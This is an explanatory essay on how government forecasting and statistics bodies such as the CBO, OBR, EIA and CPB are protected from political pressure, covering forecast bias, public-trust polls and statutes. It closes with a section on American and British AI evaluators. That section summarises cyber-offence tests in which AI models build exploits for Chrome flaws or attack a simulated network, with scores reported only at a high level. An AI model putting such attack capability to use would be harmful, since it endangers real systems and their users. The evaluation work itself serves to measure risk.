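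In *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance*, Krause and James Douglas (2005) tested the question more directly by comparing American agencies with different degrees of protection from politicians. They found little evidence that the better-protected agencies forecast more accurately. They concluded that concern for professional reputation held them all to a similar standard, which supports the rival view that the parent department matters much less. But the agencies read one another's forecasts and share most of their data. Similar errors could mean that each would forecast well alone, or that OMB keeps its forecasts close to the CBO's because Congress would notice a gap.

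Other studies have found differences. Frankel cites a 2000 study by Frendreis and Tatalovich, which found that administrations forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the CBO and the Federal Reserve. Republican administrations tended to overestimate inflation and Democratic ones to overestimate unemployment. Each party may have exaggerated the problem its own policies were meant to solve, rather than simply being optimistic.

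The CBO regularly publishes reviews of its forecasts. These report the average error and the typical size of errors separately, and compare both with those of the administration and private forecasters. The CBO's economic forecasts have generally been about as accurate as the others. In 2015 it reported that its revenue forecasts since 1982 had been too high on average, and more so over six years than over two, mainly because it had not foreseen recessions. An agency that doesn't answer to the president can therefore still have an optimistic bias, because the timing of recessions is hard to predict and a forecast that assumes normal growth every year will be too high on average.

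The 2001 forecasts show how little independence can help with that kind of mistake. Frankel blames the White House for claiming that surpluses would total nearly $5 trillion over the next ten years, which helped it win large tax cuts. The outlook soon swung to a deficit of about the same size. But in January 2001 the CBO had also projected surpluses, of $5.6 trillion. Much of the later change came from new tax cuts and spending, which the CBO must leave out because it assumes that current law will continue. Politicians learned to exploit this assumption by giving tax cuts expiry dates they did not intend to honour, so the CBO had to forecast a smaller loss of revenue than anyone expected.

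### Britain before and after 2010

Britain comes close to a before-and-after test. The Treasury made the official forecasts until 2010, when the government gave the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Frankel found that British budget forecasts three years ahead had been too optimistic by around 3% of national income. The Treasury's one-year growth forecasts had looked unbiased in the earlier period that Jonung and Larch studied, so checking only those would have missed the problem.

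The OBR has removed one source of bias, since the chancellor can no longer choose a convenient growth rate. Its evaluation reports compare past forecasts with outcomes, and separately assess the size of the errors and whether they tend to fall in one direction. They have shown that its forecasts of productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, were persistently too high. For much of the 2010s the OBR expected productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, but that recovery repeatedly failed to happen. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1%.

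If growth is 0.3 points a year lower, national income is about 1.5% lower after five years. A government that collects roughly 40% of national income in revenue would then be losing about 0.6% of national income a year by the fifth year. A finance minister would have welcomed the old forecast, but there is little sign that ministers caused it. Most other forecasters also expected a recovery, because British productivity had grown steadily for decades. The OBR's published record made the error easy to see, but correcting it still took about fifteen years.

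The two periods are hard to compare fairly. The Treasury's last forecasts covered the financial crisis, and the OBR's covered the pandemic and a jump in energy prices. Also, only part of the forecasting operation moved to the OBR in 2010, and it still relies on officials in the tax and welfare departments for much of the detailed work. That gives it better information than the European Commission has about most countries, but it also means the OBR isn't entirely outside government.

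### Rain and television audiences

Weather forecasts allow a much quicker test of incentives, because they can be checked every day. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008) examined the commercial American broadcaster's rain probabilities at 42 places over 14 months in 2004–06. The channel's forecasts for the next few days were fairly well calibrated, but it overstated small chances of rain. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that when the channel gave a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. The National Weather Service's probabilities matched the outcomes more closely.

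Silver's explanation is that viewers get angry when rain ruins a picnic but hardly notice an unexpectedly dry day. A business that needs an audience therefore has more reason than the government service to exaggerate small risks of rain. This comparison of one company with one agency is weak evidence about commercial forecasters in general. The company was also accurate in most other respects, partly because it could start from the government's observations and models.

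The exaggeration makes the forecast less useful to anyone who takes it literally. Suppose covering a building site is worth the cost only when the chance of rain is above 10%. On days when the true chance is 5%, a builder who sees a forecast of 20% pays for a cover unnecessarily. The exaggerated forecast also does worse on the Brier score, with an expected score of 0.07 on those days, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%.

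## Surveys and experiments on whether people believe official figures

Most people in Britain say they trust their national statistics office, though far fewer trust the government. In the United States, trust in official statistics has slipped since President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, but the dismissal may not be the main reason. These polls record what people say about official figures in general. Three economists tested what people do with a particular figure they suspect by running an experiment in Argentina while its government was publishing false inflation rates.

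### Trust in Britain's statistics office

In NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics*, a survey of 2,364 British adults in late 2023, 87% said they trusted the Office for National Statistics (ONS), but only 31% trusted the government. About 72% agreed that ONS figures were free from political interference, close to the 73% in 2018 and 74% in 2021 reported in NatCen's *Public confidence in official statistics* (2022). Many people evidently trust the statisticians but not the ministers who quote them, since just 32% thought the government presented official figures honestly.

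Trust in Parliament, the civil service and the Bank of England fell between 2021 and 2023, while trust in the ONS held steady, so its reputation seems partly separate from the rest of the state's. These readings can't show that the ONS's move out of the Treasury caused this, because they were all taken after the move.

The percentages leave out everyone who answered "don't know". If a fifth of people had no view, 72% of the rest would be 58% of all adults. The share of "don't knows" was also much lower in 2021 and 2023 than in 2018, when NatCen interviewed people face to face, so comparisons with earlier years need care. Only about one household in five took part, and people who distrust official bodies may be less willing to answer a survey commissioned by one.

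Belief also varied by type of statistic. The Jersey Evening Post reports that 76% thought the census was free from political interference, but only 56% thought so of employment statistics and 53% of crime statistics. The ONS publishes all three. People seem more suspicious of figures that voters use to judge ministers, whichever body the statisticians answer to.

### American polls before and after the dismissal

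Most of the apparent gap between American and British belief in official statistics comes from how the two countries' surveys treat people without a firm opinion. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) found that 37% of Americans agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate. In Britain, 83% said the same of official statistics. But 47% of the Americans neither agreed nor disagreed, and 70% of those who took a side agreed.

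The association and SSRS, a polling company, both asked Americans whether they tended to trust federal statistics, first in June 2025 and again after the dismissal on August 1. The table shows the percentage who said they did.

| | Association, June 2025 | Association, August 2025 | Association, September 2025 | SSRS, June 2025 | SSRS, March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **All adults** | 57 | 55 | 52 | 53 | 47 |
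| **Democrats** | 69 | 65 | 63 | 57 | 50 |
| **Independents** | 46 | 40 | 39 | 47 | 39 |
| **Republicans** | 47 | 53 | 46 | 56 | 53 |

The five-point fall the association found could easily be chance, since a change at least that large would occur about one time in nine if opinion had not moved. The six-point fall SSRS found is somewhat better evidence. Trust has not collapsed since then. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* puts it at 51% in September 2026 and now gives the June 2025 figure as 55%.

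The timing doesn't clearly tie the drop in trust to the dismissal either. The share who thought federal statistics were generally accurate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 36% by late July, before the dismissal, then was 39% in late August and 32% in late September. YouGov found in early August that 42% trusted federal economic data, down eight points from March, but some of that drop may have come in the spring, when the government was cutting staff. Trump's accusation that the bureau had rigged its figures could also have lowered trust among people who believed him.

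The party gap in trust differs widely between the two June polls. The association found Democrats 22 points more trusting than Republicans, while SSRS found a gap of one point. The association counted people who lean towards a party as members of it, which may explain some of the difference. Both polls sampled only about 1,100 people or fewer, split three ways. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) lists response rates of only 2–3%.

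The effect of party loyalty is much clearer when the president changes. In polling by AP-NORC (2026) on information from federal agencies of every kind, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in it rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A change in accuracy can't explain these opposite shifts, because both parties were judging the same information. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) describes the reverse under President Biden, when mistrust rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats.

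Some of the change may still be a response to what agencies did. The government had revised its longstanding advice on vaccines, which most people could have noticed whatever their party, and about six in ten people in each party had little or no trust in what it told them about vaccines.

A fall in stated trust may not change what people do. Between the two SSRS polls, the share of adults who had ever used or talked about federal statistics stayed at about 40%. Because the question covers any past use, this share would change only slowly even if habits shifted. Still, someone can distrust the unemployment rate and keep using it because nothing better is available.

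### The Argentine experiment

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports an experiment conducted in December 2012, almost six years after Argentina's government began manipulating its price index. The official index showed inflation of about 10% a year. Unofficial estimates had been about ten percentage points higher on average, and newspapers constantly discussed both.

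The researchers added their experiment to an existing online opinion survey and used the answers of 3,138 people. They told 750 of them nothing about inflation. They told everyone else that, according to one source, prices had risen by about 10%, 20% or 30% over the past year. The source was either an official indicator from INDEC, the national statistics institute, or an unofficial one from consulting firms, analysts and research centres. The researchers randomly assigned each of the six possible messages to about 400 people. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year and predicted it for the next.

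None of the messages was a lie, because each figure came from a real source. INDEC's consumer price index showed 10% inflation, its broader measure of prices across the economy showed nearly 20%, and its figure for wage growth, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation, was close to 30%. The researchers took the unofficial 10% figure from a think tank with close ties to the government.

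People who received no message put past inflation at 28.3% on average. The other groups gave these average estimates:

| Inflation rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

The three estimates in the official column rise by more than 13 points, so people did not ignore official figures. But people did not take the figures at face value, because the estimates in the official column are higher than those in the other column in every row. Respondents apparently assumed that if the government admitted to 20%, the true rate must be higher.

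Cavallo and colleagues tested a third possibility, that people added about ten percentage points to any official figure. If so, an official 10% should lead to the same estimates as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% to the same estimates as an unofficial 30%. The average estimates differed by only 0.3 points in the first pair and 1.2 in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. Predictions for the following year showed a similar pattern.

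This fits the earlier model of a reader who subtracts a known bias but gives less weight to a report whose bias is uncertain. Argentines had a good idea of the bias but couldn't know it exactly, so an official figure should have slightly less influence than an unofficial one even after the correction. Raising the unofficial rate from 20% to 30% raised the average estimate by 5.9 points, which implies a weight of roughly 0.59. Raising the official rate from 10% to 20% raised it by 5.0 points, a weight of roughly 0.50. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to rule out chance.

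One result doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, in which everyone gives the message the same weight. People told of an unofficial figure of 30% gave an average estimate of 34.8%, while the average without any message was 28.3%. Equal weighting would put the average between 28.3% and 30%. It can be higher if people who had guessed low moved up towards 30% and people who had guessed high didn't move.

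Other results also suggest that Argentines reacted more to bad news. Raising the unofficial rate from 10% to 20% moved the average estimate by only 2.5 points, less than half the effect of raising it from 20% to 30%. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people had come to suspect any low inflation figure, even an unofficial one, but they had no experiment from before the manipulation to test this. Between September 2008 and July 2009, unofficial inflation fell by 13 points, but households' median expectation fell by only 7. If suspicion was the cause, the manipulation had made it harder to persuade people of a real fall in inflation.

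About 61% of the respondents had completed college or similar education, compared with 16% of Argentina's population, and only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who won 54% of the vote in 2011. Reweighting the answers to match the population gave similar results. The researchers warn that roughly half the reaction in such experiments may be spurious, for instance because people's answers drift towards a number they have just read. That would exaggerate how far estimates moved, but it wouldn't easily explain why the same number had different effects depending on its source.

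A more serious limit is that few countries give the public so much help in correcting a figure. An American who distrusts the monthly jobs count may not know which way to adjust it. Trump accused the bureau of making the figures look worse, while someone alarmed by his dismissal of its head might expect a new one to make them look better. People who don't know which way to adjust the figure can only give it less weight.

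Cavallo and colleagues cite their own earlier survey, in which 32% of Americans distrusted official inflation statistics. Their inflation expectations were 50% higher, on average, than those of people who trusted the statistics. But believing that inflation is high could cause the distrust, since someone who sees prices rising fast at the supermarket has a reason to doubt a low official figure.

### Investors and economists

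Investors in Argentina quickly realised that the index would understate what they were owed on the government's inflation-linked bonds, and the price of the bonds fell. The government saved on payments in the short run, but its own pension funds held most of these bonds, and it had to pay much higher interest on new debt. In February 2012 *The Economist* replaced the official figures with an index from PriceStats, a company connected with Cavallo's online price project.

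The American dismissal is harder to study in this way, because it came on the same day as a weak jobs report and large downward revisions. Any movement in share or bond prices that day could be a reaction to the economic news. A better test would compare how far prices move in response to jobs reports before and after the dismissal. If traders trust the figures less, a surprise of the same size should move prices less.

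British economists trust some figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) more than others. In September 2026, 18 of them answered the CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics*. About three-fifths had high confidence in the ONS's consumer price figures. Half had low or very low confidence in its labour market figures, which depend on the survey that many households had stopped answering. The sample is tiny, but the economists' doubts match a known fault in the data. The ONS produces both sets of figures under the same board, so its place in government can't explain the difference in confidence.

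Staff losses at American agencies have disrupted the work of people who use federal data. In SSRS's *Voices from the Data Community* (2026), many users said that nothing could replace good federal data and that disruptions had led them to delay, shrink or cancel projects. They complained that tools were broken and that they had nobody to ask for help, but they often praised the remaining staff for keeping the quality high.

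### Whether the public notices the department

Many people barely know the statistical agencies, so they could not say which department an agency belongs to. In the American Statistical Association's 2025 polls, 42% of adults said they were not familiar with federal statistical agencies at all. In the British survey, 72% of people who had never heard of the ONS still said they trusted it, presumably reacting to its name or to official bodies in general. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, reports that only 22% knew of the Authority. Yet 94% thought it important to have a body that keeps politics out of official statistics.

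Northern Ireland offers a rough comparison, because its statistics agency, NISRA, is part of the Department of Finance. In a 2024 survey reported by NISRA, 78% of respondents believed its figures were free from political interference, compared with 72% in a separate survey about the ONS. The surveys covered different populations in different years, so the six-point difference means little. But the results give no sign that being part of a finance ministry has reduced public trust in NISRA.

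People's stated trust in scientists varies with the employer named in the question. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a King's College London survey of 4,262 British adults, in which 63% had high trust in scientists overall, but only 42% had high trust in those working in government and 34% in those working in private companies. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that 87% trusted university researchers to follow the rules and 69% trusted government researchers to do so. People may picture different kinds of work when they hear "government" and "university", so the employer may not account for the whole gap.

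An experiment described in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Levels of Public Trust* comes closer to isolating the effect of the organisation. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for sharing data, and the organisations involved affected their choices more than the purpose of the sharing or its rules. However, trusting an organisation with data is different from believing its forecasts. A direct test would show people the same forecast attributed to different departments, much as the Argentine experiment varied the source of an inflation figure.

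## Laws and charters that protect forecasters inside government

Legislators have written detailed rules about what a parent department may do to its forecasting agency. Congress kept the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces American energy statistics and forecasts, inside the Department of Energy but lets it publish reports without the department's approval. It attached the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to Congress. In Britain, Parliament passed separate laws for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and the UK Statistics Authority. The Dutch economic forecaster, the CPB, is formally part of the economics ministry, and its protection depends much more on custom.

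The table compares the four bodies that rely on statutes. The American statutes are the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section (1977) and its *Establishment* section for the CBO (1974). The British statutes are the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* and the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*.

| | EIA | CBO | OBR | UK Statistics Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
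| **Who appoints the head** | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, for four years | The Chancellor, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee, for five years | The monarch formally appoints the chair, for up to five years, and the chief executive |
| **Who can dismiss the head** | The law sets no term and no limits on dismissal | Either house of Congress, by resolution | The Chancellor, for listed reasons and with the committee's consent | The monarch can dismiss the chair for listed reasons; the chief executive's terms of employment can cover dismissal |
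| **Who controls money or staff numbers** | Congress, through a separate heading in the Energy Department's funds | Congress | The Treasury | The Minister for the Civil Service must approve staff numbers |
| **Who must approve reports** | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but ministers set the rules on who sees figures early |
| **Data it can demand** | Energy companies' reports, including yearly accounts from the major producers | Any available material from government agencies that the director finds necessary | All government information it reasonably needs | Information from public bodies, with some exceptions |
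| **Policy advice** | Must give the department's other offices analysis on request | Sets out alternatives for Congress | May not consider alternative policies | Advises on statistics |

### Clearance, dismissal and data

The EIA has the most explicit exemption from clearance. Its head does not need approval from "any other officer or employee of the United States" for the substance of a statistical or forecasting report. Congress had put nearly the same sentence in a 1976 law for an earlier energy information office. The U.S. Code section containing that sentence also required the office to publish documentation with each forecast and audit its own methods.

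The law's wording has gaps. Congress exempted the EIA from needing approval to collect and analyse data only within the Energy Department, so officials elsewhere in the government might still have a say in what the EIA asks companies. And a department that has no control over a report's substance can still argue about its timing or the press release.

The same law requires the EIA to promptly give its information to any other office in the department that asks for it. In 1977 those offices included a new Economic Regulatory Administration, so an oil company filling in an EIA form had reason to wonder whether regulators would read it. The 2024 White House rule on statistical agencies instead keeps confidential data away from regulators.

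The law makes the director of the CBO easy to dismiss, because either house can do it alone, by resolution, without giving a reason. The timing of the job gives some protection. Each term ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election (next in 2027), so congressional leaders choose a director soon after the midterm elections instead of during a presidential campaign. In practice, the chairs of the two budget committees recommend a candidate by letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019).

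The OBR's chair is much better protected. The Chancellor can dismiss the chair only for reasons such as misconduct, bankruptcy or inability to do the job, and only if the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, agrees. George Osborne, the chancellor who set up the OBR, wanted the committee to have this veto so that nobody could doubt the office's independence. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) says his argument might also apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. The Statistics Authority is one such body, but the 2007 Act gives MPs no such veto over its chair.

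Outside forecasters who lack the government's data tend to borrow its forecasts, along with their bias, so the right to demand data matters nearly as much as job security. Congress strengthened the CBO's right in September 2024. Before then, agencies could withhold material if disclosing it would break the law. Now they must supply it as long as the CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency is required to, and a later law can narrow this right only if it specifically mentions the provision. The Statistics Authority has a weaker power over central government. If a department refuses a request, the Authority can put the request and the refusal before Parliament, but this works only if the department's officials want to avoid the embarrassment.

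Parliament also left each British body to choose its methods, with one exception. The Treasury writes a charter that can guide the OBR on when to forecast, but not on how. The Statistics Authority has similar freedom except over the retail prices index, an old measure of inflation that determines payments on some government bonds. If the Bank of England thinks a change to the index would seriously harm the holders of certain older bonds, the Authority needs the Chancellor's consent to make it. The Chancellor is also responsible for the government's borrowing, and those bonds carry terms about early repayment if the index changes.

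### How a budget forecast gets published

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes, with dates, how the office produced its forecast for the Budget of October 28, 2026. The government announced the Budget's date on July 31, nearly thirteen weeks ahead. An agreement between the OBR and the departments it works with requires at least ten weeks' notice.

The OBR forecast the economy first, ignoring any policies the Chancellor might be planning. It finished on September 8 and sent the results to the tax and spending departments. Officials there used them to estimate receipts and costs, and replied the same day. OBR staff questioned these officials about their methods and the latest tax data. On September 18, the OBR completed a full forecast of the public finances, without new measures, and sent it to the Chancellor.

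After that date, the OBR would reopen its underlying forecast only for an exceptional change in the outlook, and it decided that none had occurred. This freeze is probably the best protection in the process. The Chancellor has to know how much money is available before writing a Budget, but after the freeze, someone who dislikes the underlying forecast can no longer ask for a more favourable one.

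The Treasury sent a first package of measures on September 25 and received a rough estimate of their effects a week later. On October 9 it supplied the final measures that could affect the economy, and on October 20 it supplied the rest. Government departments drafted estimates of what each measure would cost or raise, and the OBR asked for more information about many of the drafts, or for changes to them, before certifying them. On October 22 the OBR sent the Treasury the finished forecast. The Chancellor and a list of advisers and officials got a near-final draft of the report that day and the final version four days later.

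The Chancellor's staff had the draft budget forecast for six days before the public saw it, while the US Secretary of Agriculture sees a crop report only a few minutes early. The comparison is a little unfair to the British, because a budget forecast depends on what is in the Budget, so the forecasters and the Treasury have to exchange drafts. Crop forecasters don't need to do this, since the harvest doesn't depend on what the Secretary decides that morning.

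The Treasury changed one measure slightly after the deadline for checking costs. The OBR used the government's estimate but refused to certify it, and said so in the foreword to its report. It also disclosed that the Treasury had altered two other measures too late for the economic forecast to include them. Such disclosure is a mild penalty, and it works only if people read it.

The Treasury had also asked to see only one version of the forecast before adding its measures, rather than the several interim versions it had seen in recent years. Seeing fewer versions gives ministers fewer chances to complain about an unwelcome draft, but also less warning of bad news. The OBR reported that nobody had pressed it to change its conclusions. This is its own account, but outsiders can check part of it against the log the OBR publishes of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers.

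### Dates, early access and comment

A government that can't change a forecast may still be able to choose when it comes out. Fixed dates make delays easy to notice. Congress, for example, requires the CBO to report to its budget committees by February 15 each year. The OBR must forecast at least twice a year, but the Chancellor effectively chooses when by setting the date of the Budget.

Parliament has also stopped ministers from avoiding an awkward forecast by announcing a large measure without asking for one. Since October 2024, the Treasury has had to request an OBR forecast before a minister tells the Commons about any tax or spending measure above a certain size. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and prepare its own report on the cost. Temporary emergency measures are exempt.

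British ministers have kept control over early access to statistics. In 2007, Parliament let the UK Statistics Authority write a code of practice for official figures but barred it from covering pre-release access, which ministers regulate by order. When Michael Scholar chaired the Authority, its *Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics* recommended changes to help restore public confidence. A committee of MPs later agreed that as few people as possible should see figures early, and only a few hours before release. According to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*, the committee also wanted the Authority to take over setting the rules.

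Ministers still had the power in 2026. Scotland's parliament went further in 2021 for Scottish statistics. With some exceptions, it ended early access to figures on national income and retail sales, and limited it to one working day for other economic statistics. The parliament could do this because early access mainly benefits ministers, who have little reason to give it up themselves.

In 1972, the White House budget office formalized a rule that political officials wait an hour after a statistical release before commenting, which lets reporters hear the statisticians' explanation first. The rule is a sensible protection against spin, but it could not prevent Erika McEntarfer's firing from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

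The budget office wrote the 2024 rule on statistical agencies, so a later administration could revise the rule's ban on clearance without going to Congress, whereas removing the EIA's protection would take a new law.

### A forecast published too early

On Budget day, November 26, 2025, people outside the government opened the OBR's forecast before its official release because the OBR's website was wrongly configured. This failure had little to do with pressure from ministers. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on December 1.

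The office's independence was part of the cause. In the House of Commons debate *OBR*, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson cited the investigators' point that the OBR ran its own website outside the government's network, apparently to be fully independent of the Treasury. The office has about 52 staff and £6.4 million a year, according to a UK government job advertisement. It can't easily afford the security specialists that a large department can share among its agencies.

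The first investigation was too quick to include a deeper forensic check of earlier forecasts, according to the House of Commons' *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025). The investigators urged the government to arrange one, and a Treasury minister promised to do so.

For its next forecast, in March 2026, the OBR gave up some of its separation from the Treasury. The OBR announced in *Headline news* (2026) that the report would appear on the Treasury's website after the Chancellor's statement. In a written answer, HM Treasury's *Budgets* (2026), a minister said that the OBR had requested this. The minister also quoted a security review that saw no threat to the OBR's independence because the Treasury would learn nothing new. This is convincing, since the Treasury already gets the drafts days in advance. Whoever runs the website can also hold a report back, but everyone would notice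 on Budget day.

Hughes resigned, so the committee's veto over dismissal did not apply. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel, whom the committee approved in July 2026. Because the 2011 Act sets no deadline for a nomination and MPs can't nominate a candidate themselves, a chancellor who dislikes the OBR could leave the chair empty for a long time.

The OBR managed the gap fairly well because three people share responsibility for its forecasts. The two who remained, Tom Josephs and David Miles, ran it together and produced the March forecast. A vacancy is riskier for an agency with a single head. Congress reduced this risk at the CBO by letting directors stay after their terms end until leaders choose a successor, and by having the deputy take over if the post falls vacant.

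### Money and bad work

Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB who led an outside review of the OBR, thinks underfunding is a bigger danger to a forecaster than the dismissal of its head. Everyone notices a dismissal, she told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), but an underfunded office gradually becomes unable to do its work and then loses its reputation.

Under British law, the Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss the OBR's chair but not to cut the office's budget. Van Geest's review proposed that the Chancellor should at least inform the committee of a major cut. It found the OBR's funding broadly adequate but raised concerns about the upkeep of its forecasting models. Staff with an urgent deadline will put off routine maintenance, and outsiders would not see the resulting damage for years.

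Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the same hearing that the OBR should have the resources to forecast tax revenue itself. Perhaps ten people at the CBO spend part of their time on this. They might not do better than the tax department, he said, but their figures would be more clearly separate from the government's. The CBO has more than five times as many staff as the OBR, so it can more easily assign people to this work.

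Congress protected part of the EIA's work by requiring specific surveys, such as one on how manufacturers use energy. The agency can't legally drop these surveys when it is short of money, but Congress can relax the requirement. In 1992 it required the manufacturing survey at least every two years, and since 2014 it has required one every four. The same section of the law sets no timetable for forecasts and no minimum number of staff. A department could leave half the EIA's posts empty without ever requiring the agency to get its reports cleared. Something similar has happened to the National Center for Education Statistics.

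Strong protection from ministers can also protect poor work, as the problems with Britain's labour force survey suggest. The 2007 Act does let the Minister for the Cabinet Office give the Statistics Authority instructions if the minister thinks it has seriously failed, and take over its functions if it disobeys. The minister must publish the instructions and put them before Parliament. But a minister who used this power during a row over unemployment figures would look like a politician taking control of the statistics, even if the complaint was fair.

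Outside reviewers can criticise an agency's work without raising that suspicion. The OBR must assess the accuracy of its own forecasts every year, and its non-executive members must commission an outside review at least every five years. The EIA's law still calls for a yearly professional audit, but in 1995 Congress repealed the separate section that described it.

### Whether custom can replace statute

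The CPB is legally part of a ministry, yet Dutch parties respect it enough to submit their election programmes for costing, according to van Geest. Parties have to describe their policies in detail, and the work takes months. The CPB also publishes lists of possible policies with estimates of their effects, and takes care to include options for every kind of party.

Under the 2011 Act, the OBR must take account of the government's policies but may not consider the effect of any alternatives. This rule keeps it out of party politics but makes it somewhat less useful. For example, it can warn that debt will become unsustainable but has felt unable to publish options for preventing that. Van Geest's review nevertheless advised against letting the OBR cost manifestos, because people in Britain feared it would look partisan.

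Coalition politics probably explains much of the difference. No Dutch party expects to govern alone, so each will have to bargain with others over a budget, and the bargaining is easier when they agree on what policies would cost. A party that discredited the CPB could make its own next coalition talks harder. In Britain, one party usually controls the budget, so it has less need for costings that other parties accept.

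The Dutch also divide the unpopular work among several bodies. The government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but it makes its own budget forecast. The Council of State, a separate body, then judges whether the plans break the spending limits. In Britain, the OBR both makes the official forecast and judges whether the Chancellor is meeting the government's targets, so it gets the blame when there is no money to spend. After a year of such attacks, the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected calls to fundamentally change the office's position or independence.

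Custom also helps protect the CBO. Congress asks it for alternative ways to allocate money, but the office makes no recommendations because, according to Elmendorf, it believes those decisions belong to elected leaders. As director, Elmendorf never spoke to the head of the president's budget office or to political appointees at the Treasury. Analysts on both sides talked instead, which let them share information while giving politicians fewer chances to apply pressure. These habits have helped the CBO build 50 years of credibility, even though the law lets either house dismiss its director without giving a reason.

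Van Geest led the CPB and is proud of it, so her account may flatter it, and even she said that parties do not consistently follow the custom of submitting their programmes to it before elections. Most parties in the present Dutch government did so, but only one in the previous government had. A statute would not have made the others take part willingly, but it can set a term of office or grant a right to data from the first day, whereas Dutch parties have had since 1945 to get used to the CPB.

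## Where public AI evaluation bodies sit, and what has happened to them

The American and British AI evaluators have neither a statute like the OBR's nor eighty years of custom like the CPB's. Both governments created theirs by announcement in November 2023 and have since changed the bodies' names, tasks and reporting lines in the same way, without legislation.

### What the evaluators do

Public evaluators test what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards resist misuse, sometimes before its release and sometimes after. One common test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a version of the software that contains it and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American centre CAISI, reports that this Chinese model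 earned 21.4% of the available points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

In another test, the model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. But the network has no defenders, and its designers deliberately left a way in. The score measures a capability, and somebody still has to judge how many real companies such a model would endanger. That judgement is much harder to check afterwards than a rain forecast.

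The American centre combines its test results into one scale, on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. The scale makes models easy to compare, but it can hide how little evidence supports a model's position, as with Kimi K3, whose position was based only on ExploitBench.

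Anyone can test an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers. CAISI needed the companies' help to measure the full abilities of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it used versions the public can't get, with some of their safeguards switched off. Evaluators also need that help to test a model before its release, as the British and American institutes jointly did in late 2024 with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute published both evaluations.

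### One American centre, three names

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department laboratory that had once tested the battery powder AD-X2. The institute's first tasks were to help write standards for testing AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. Companies voluntarily shared details of their models with the institute.

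In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that governments had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised to free innovators from such standards. The centre stayed in NIST, but its new mandate made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

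This wording changed the centre's main client. Britain's AI Security Institute says it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. The American centre exists mainly to help companies, which is a natural task for the Commerce Department and probably makes companies more willing to hand over their models. But finding that one of those models is dangerous would upset the companies the centre is meant to serve.

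Under the mandate, the centre also had to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. Some limit was sensible because a small office can't test everything. This one has been looser than it looks, since in October 2026 the centre helped write guidance on AI agents that act without authorisation, a risk not among the examples.

The last task on the list, representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, is harder to combine with testing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has never had a comparable job. If the centre reported a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the report in support of a new rule, and the centre would then have to argue against that rule.

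The centre's present name came from President Trump. At a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, he said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and backed self-regulation by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). By October 16 the centre was calling itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

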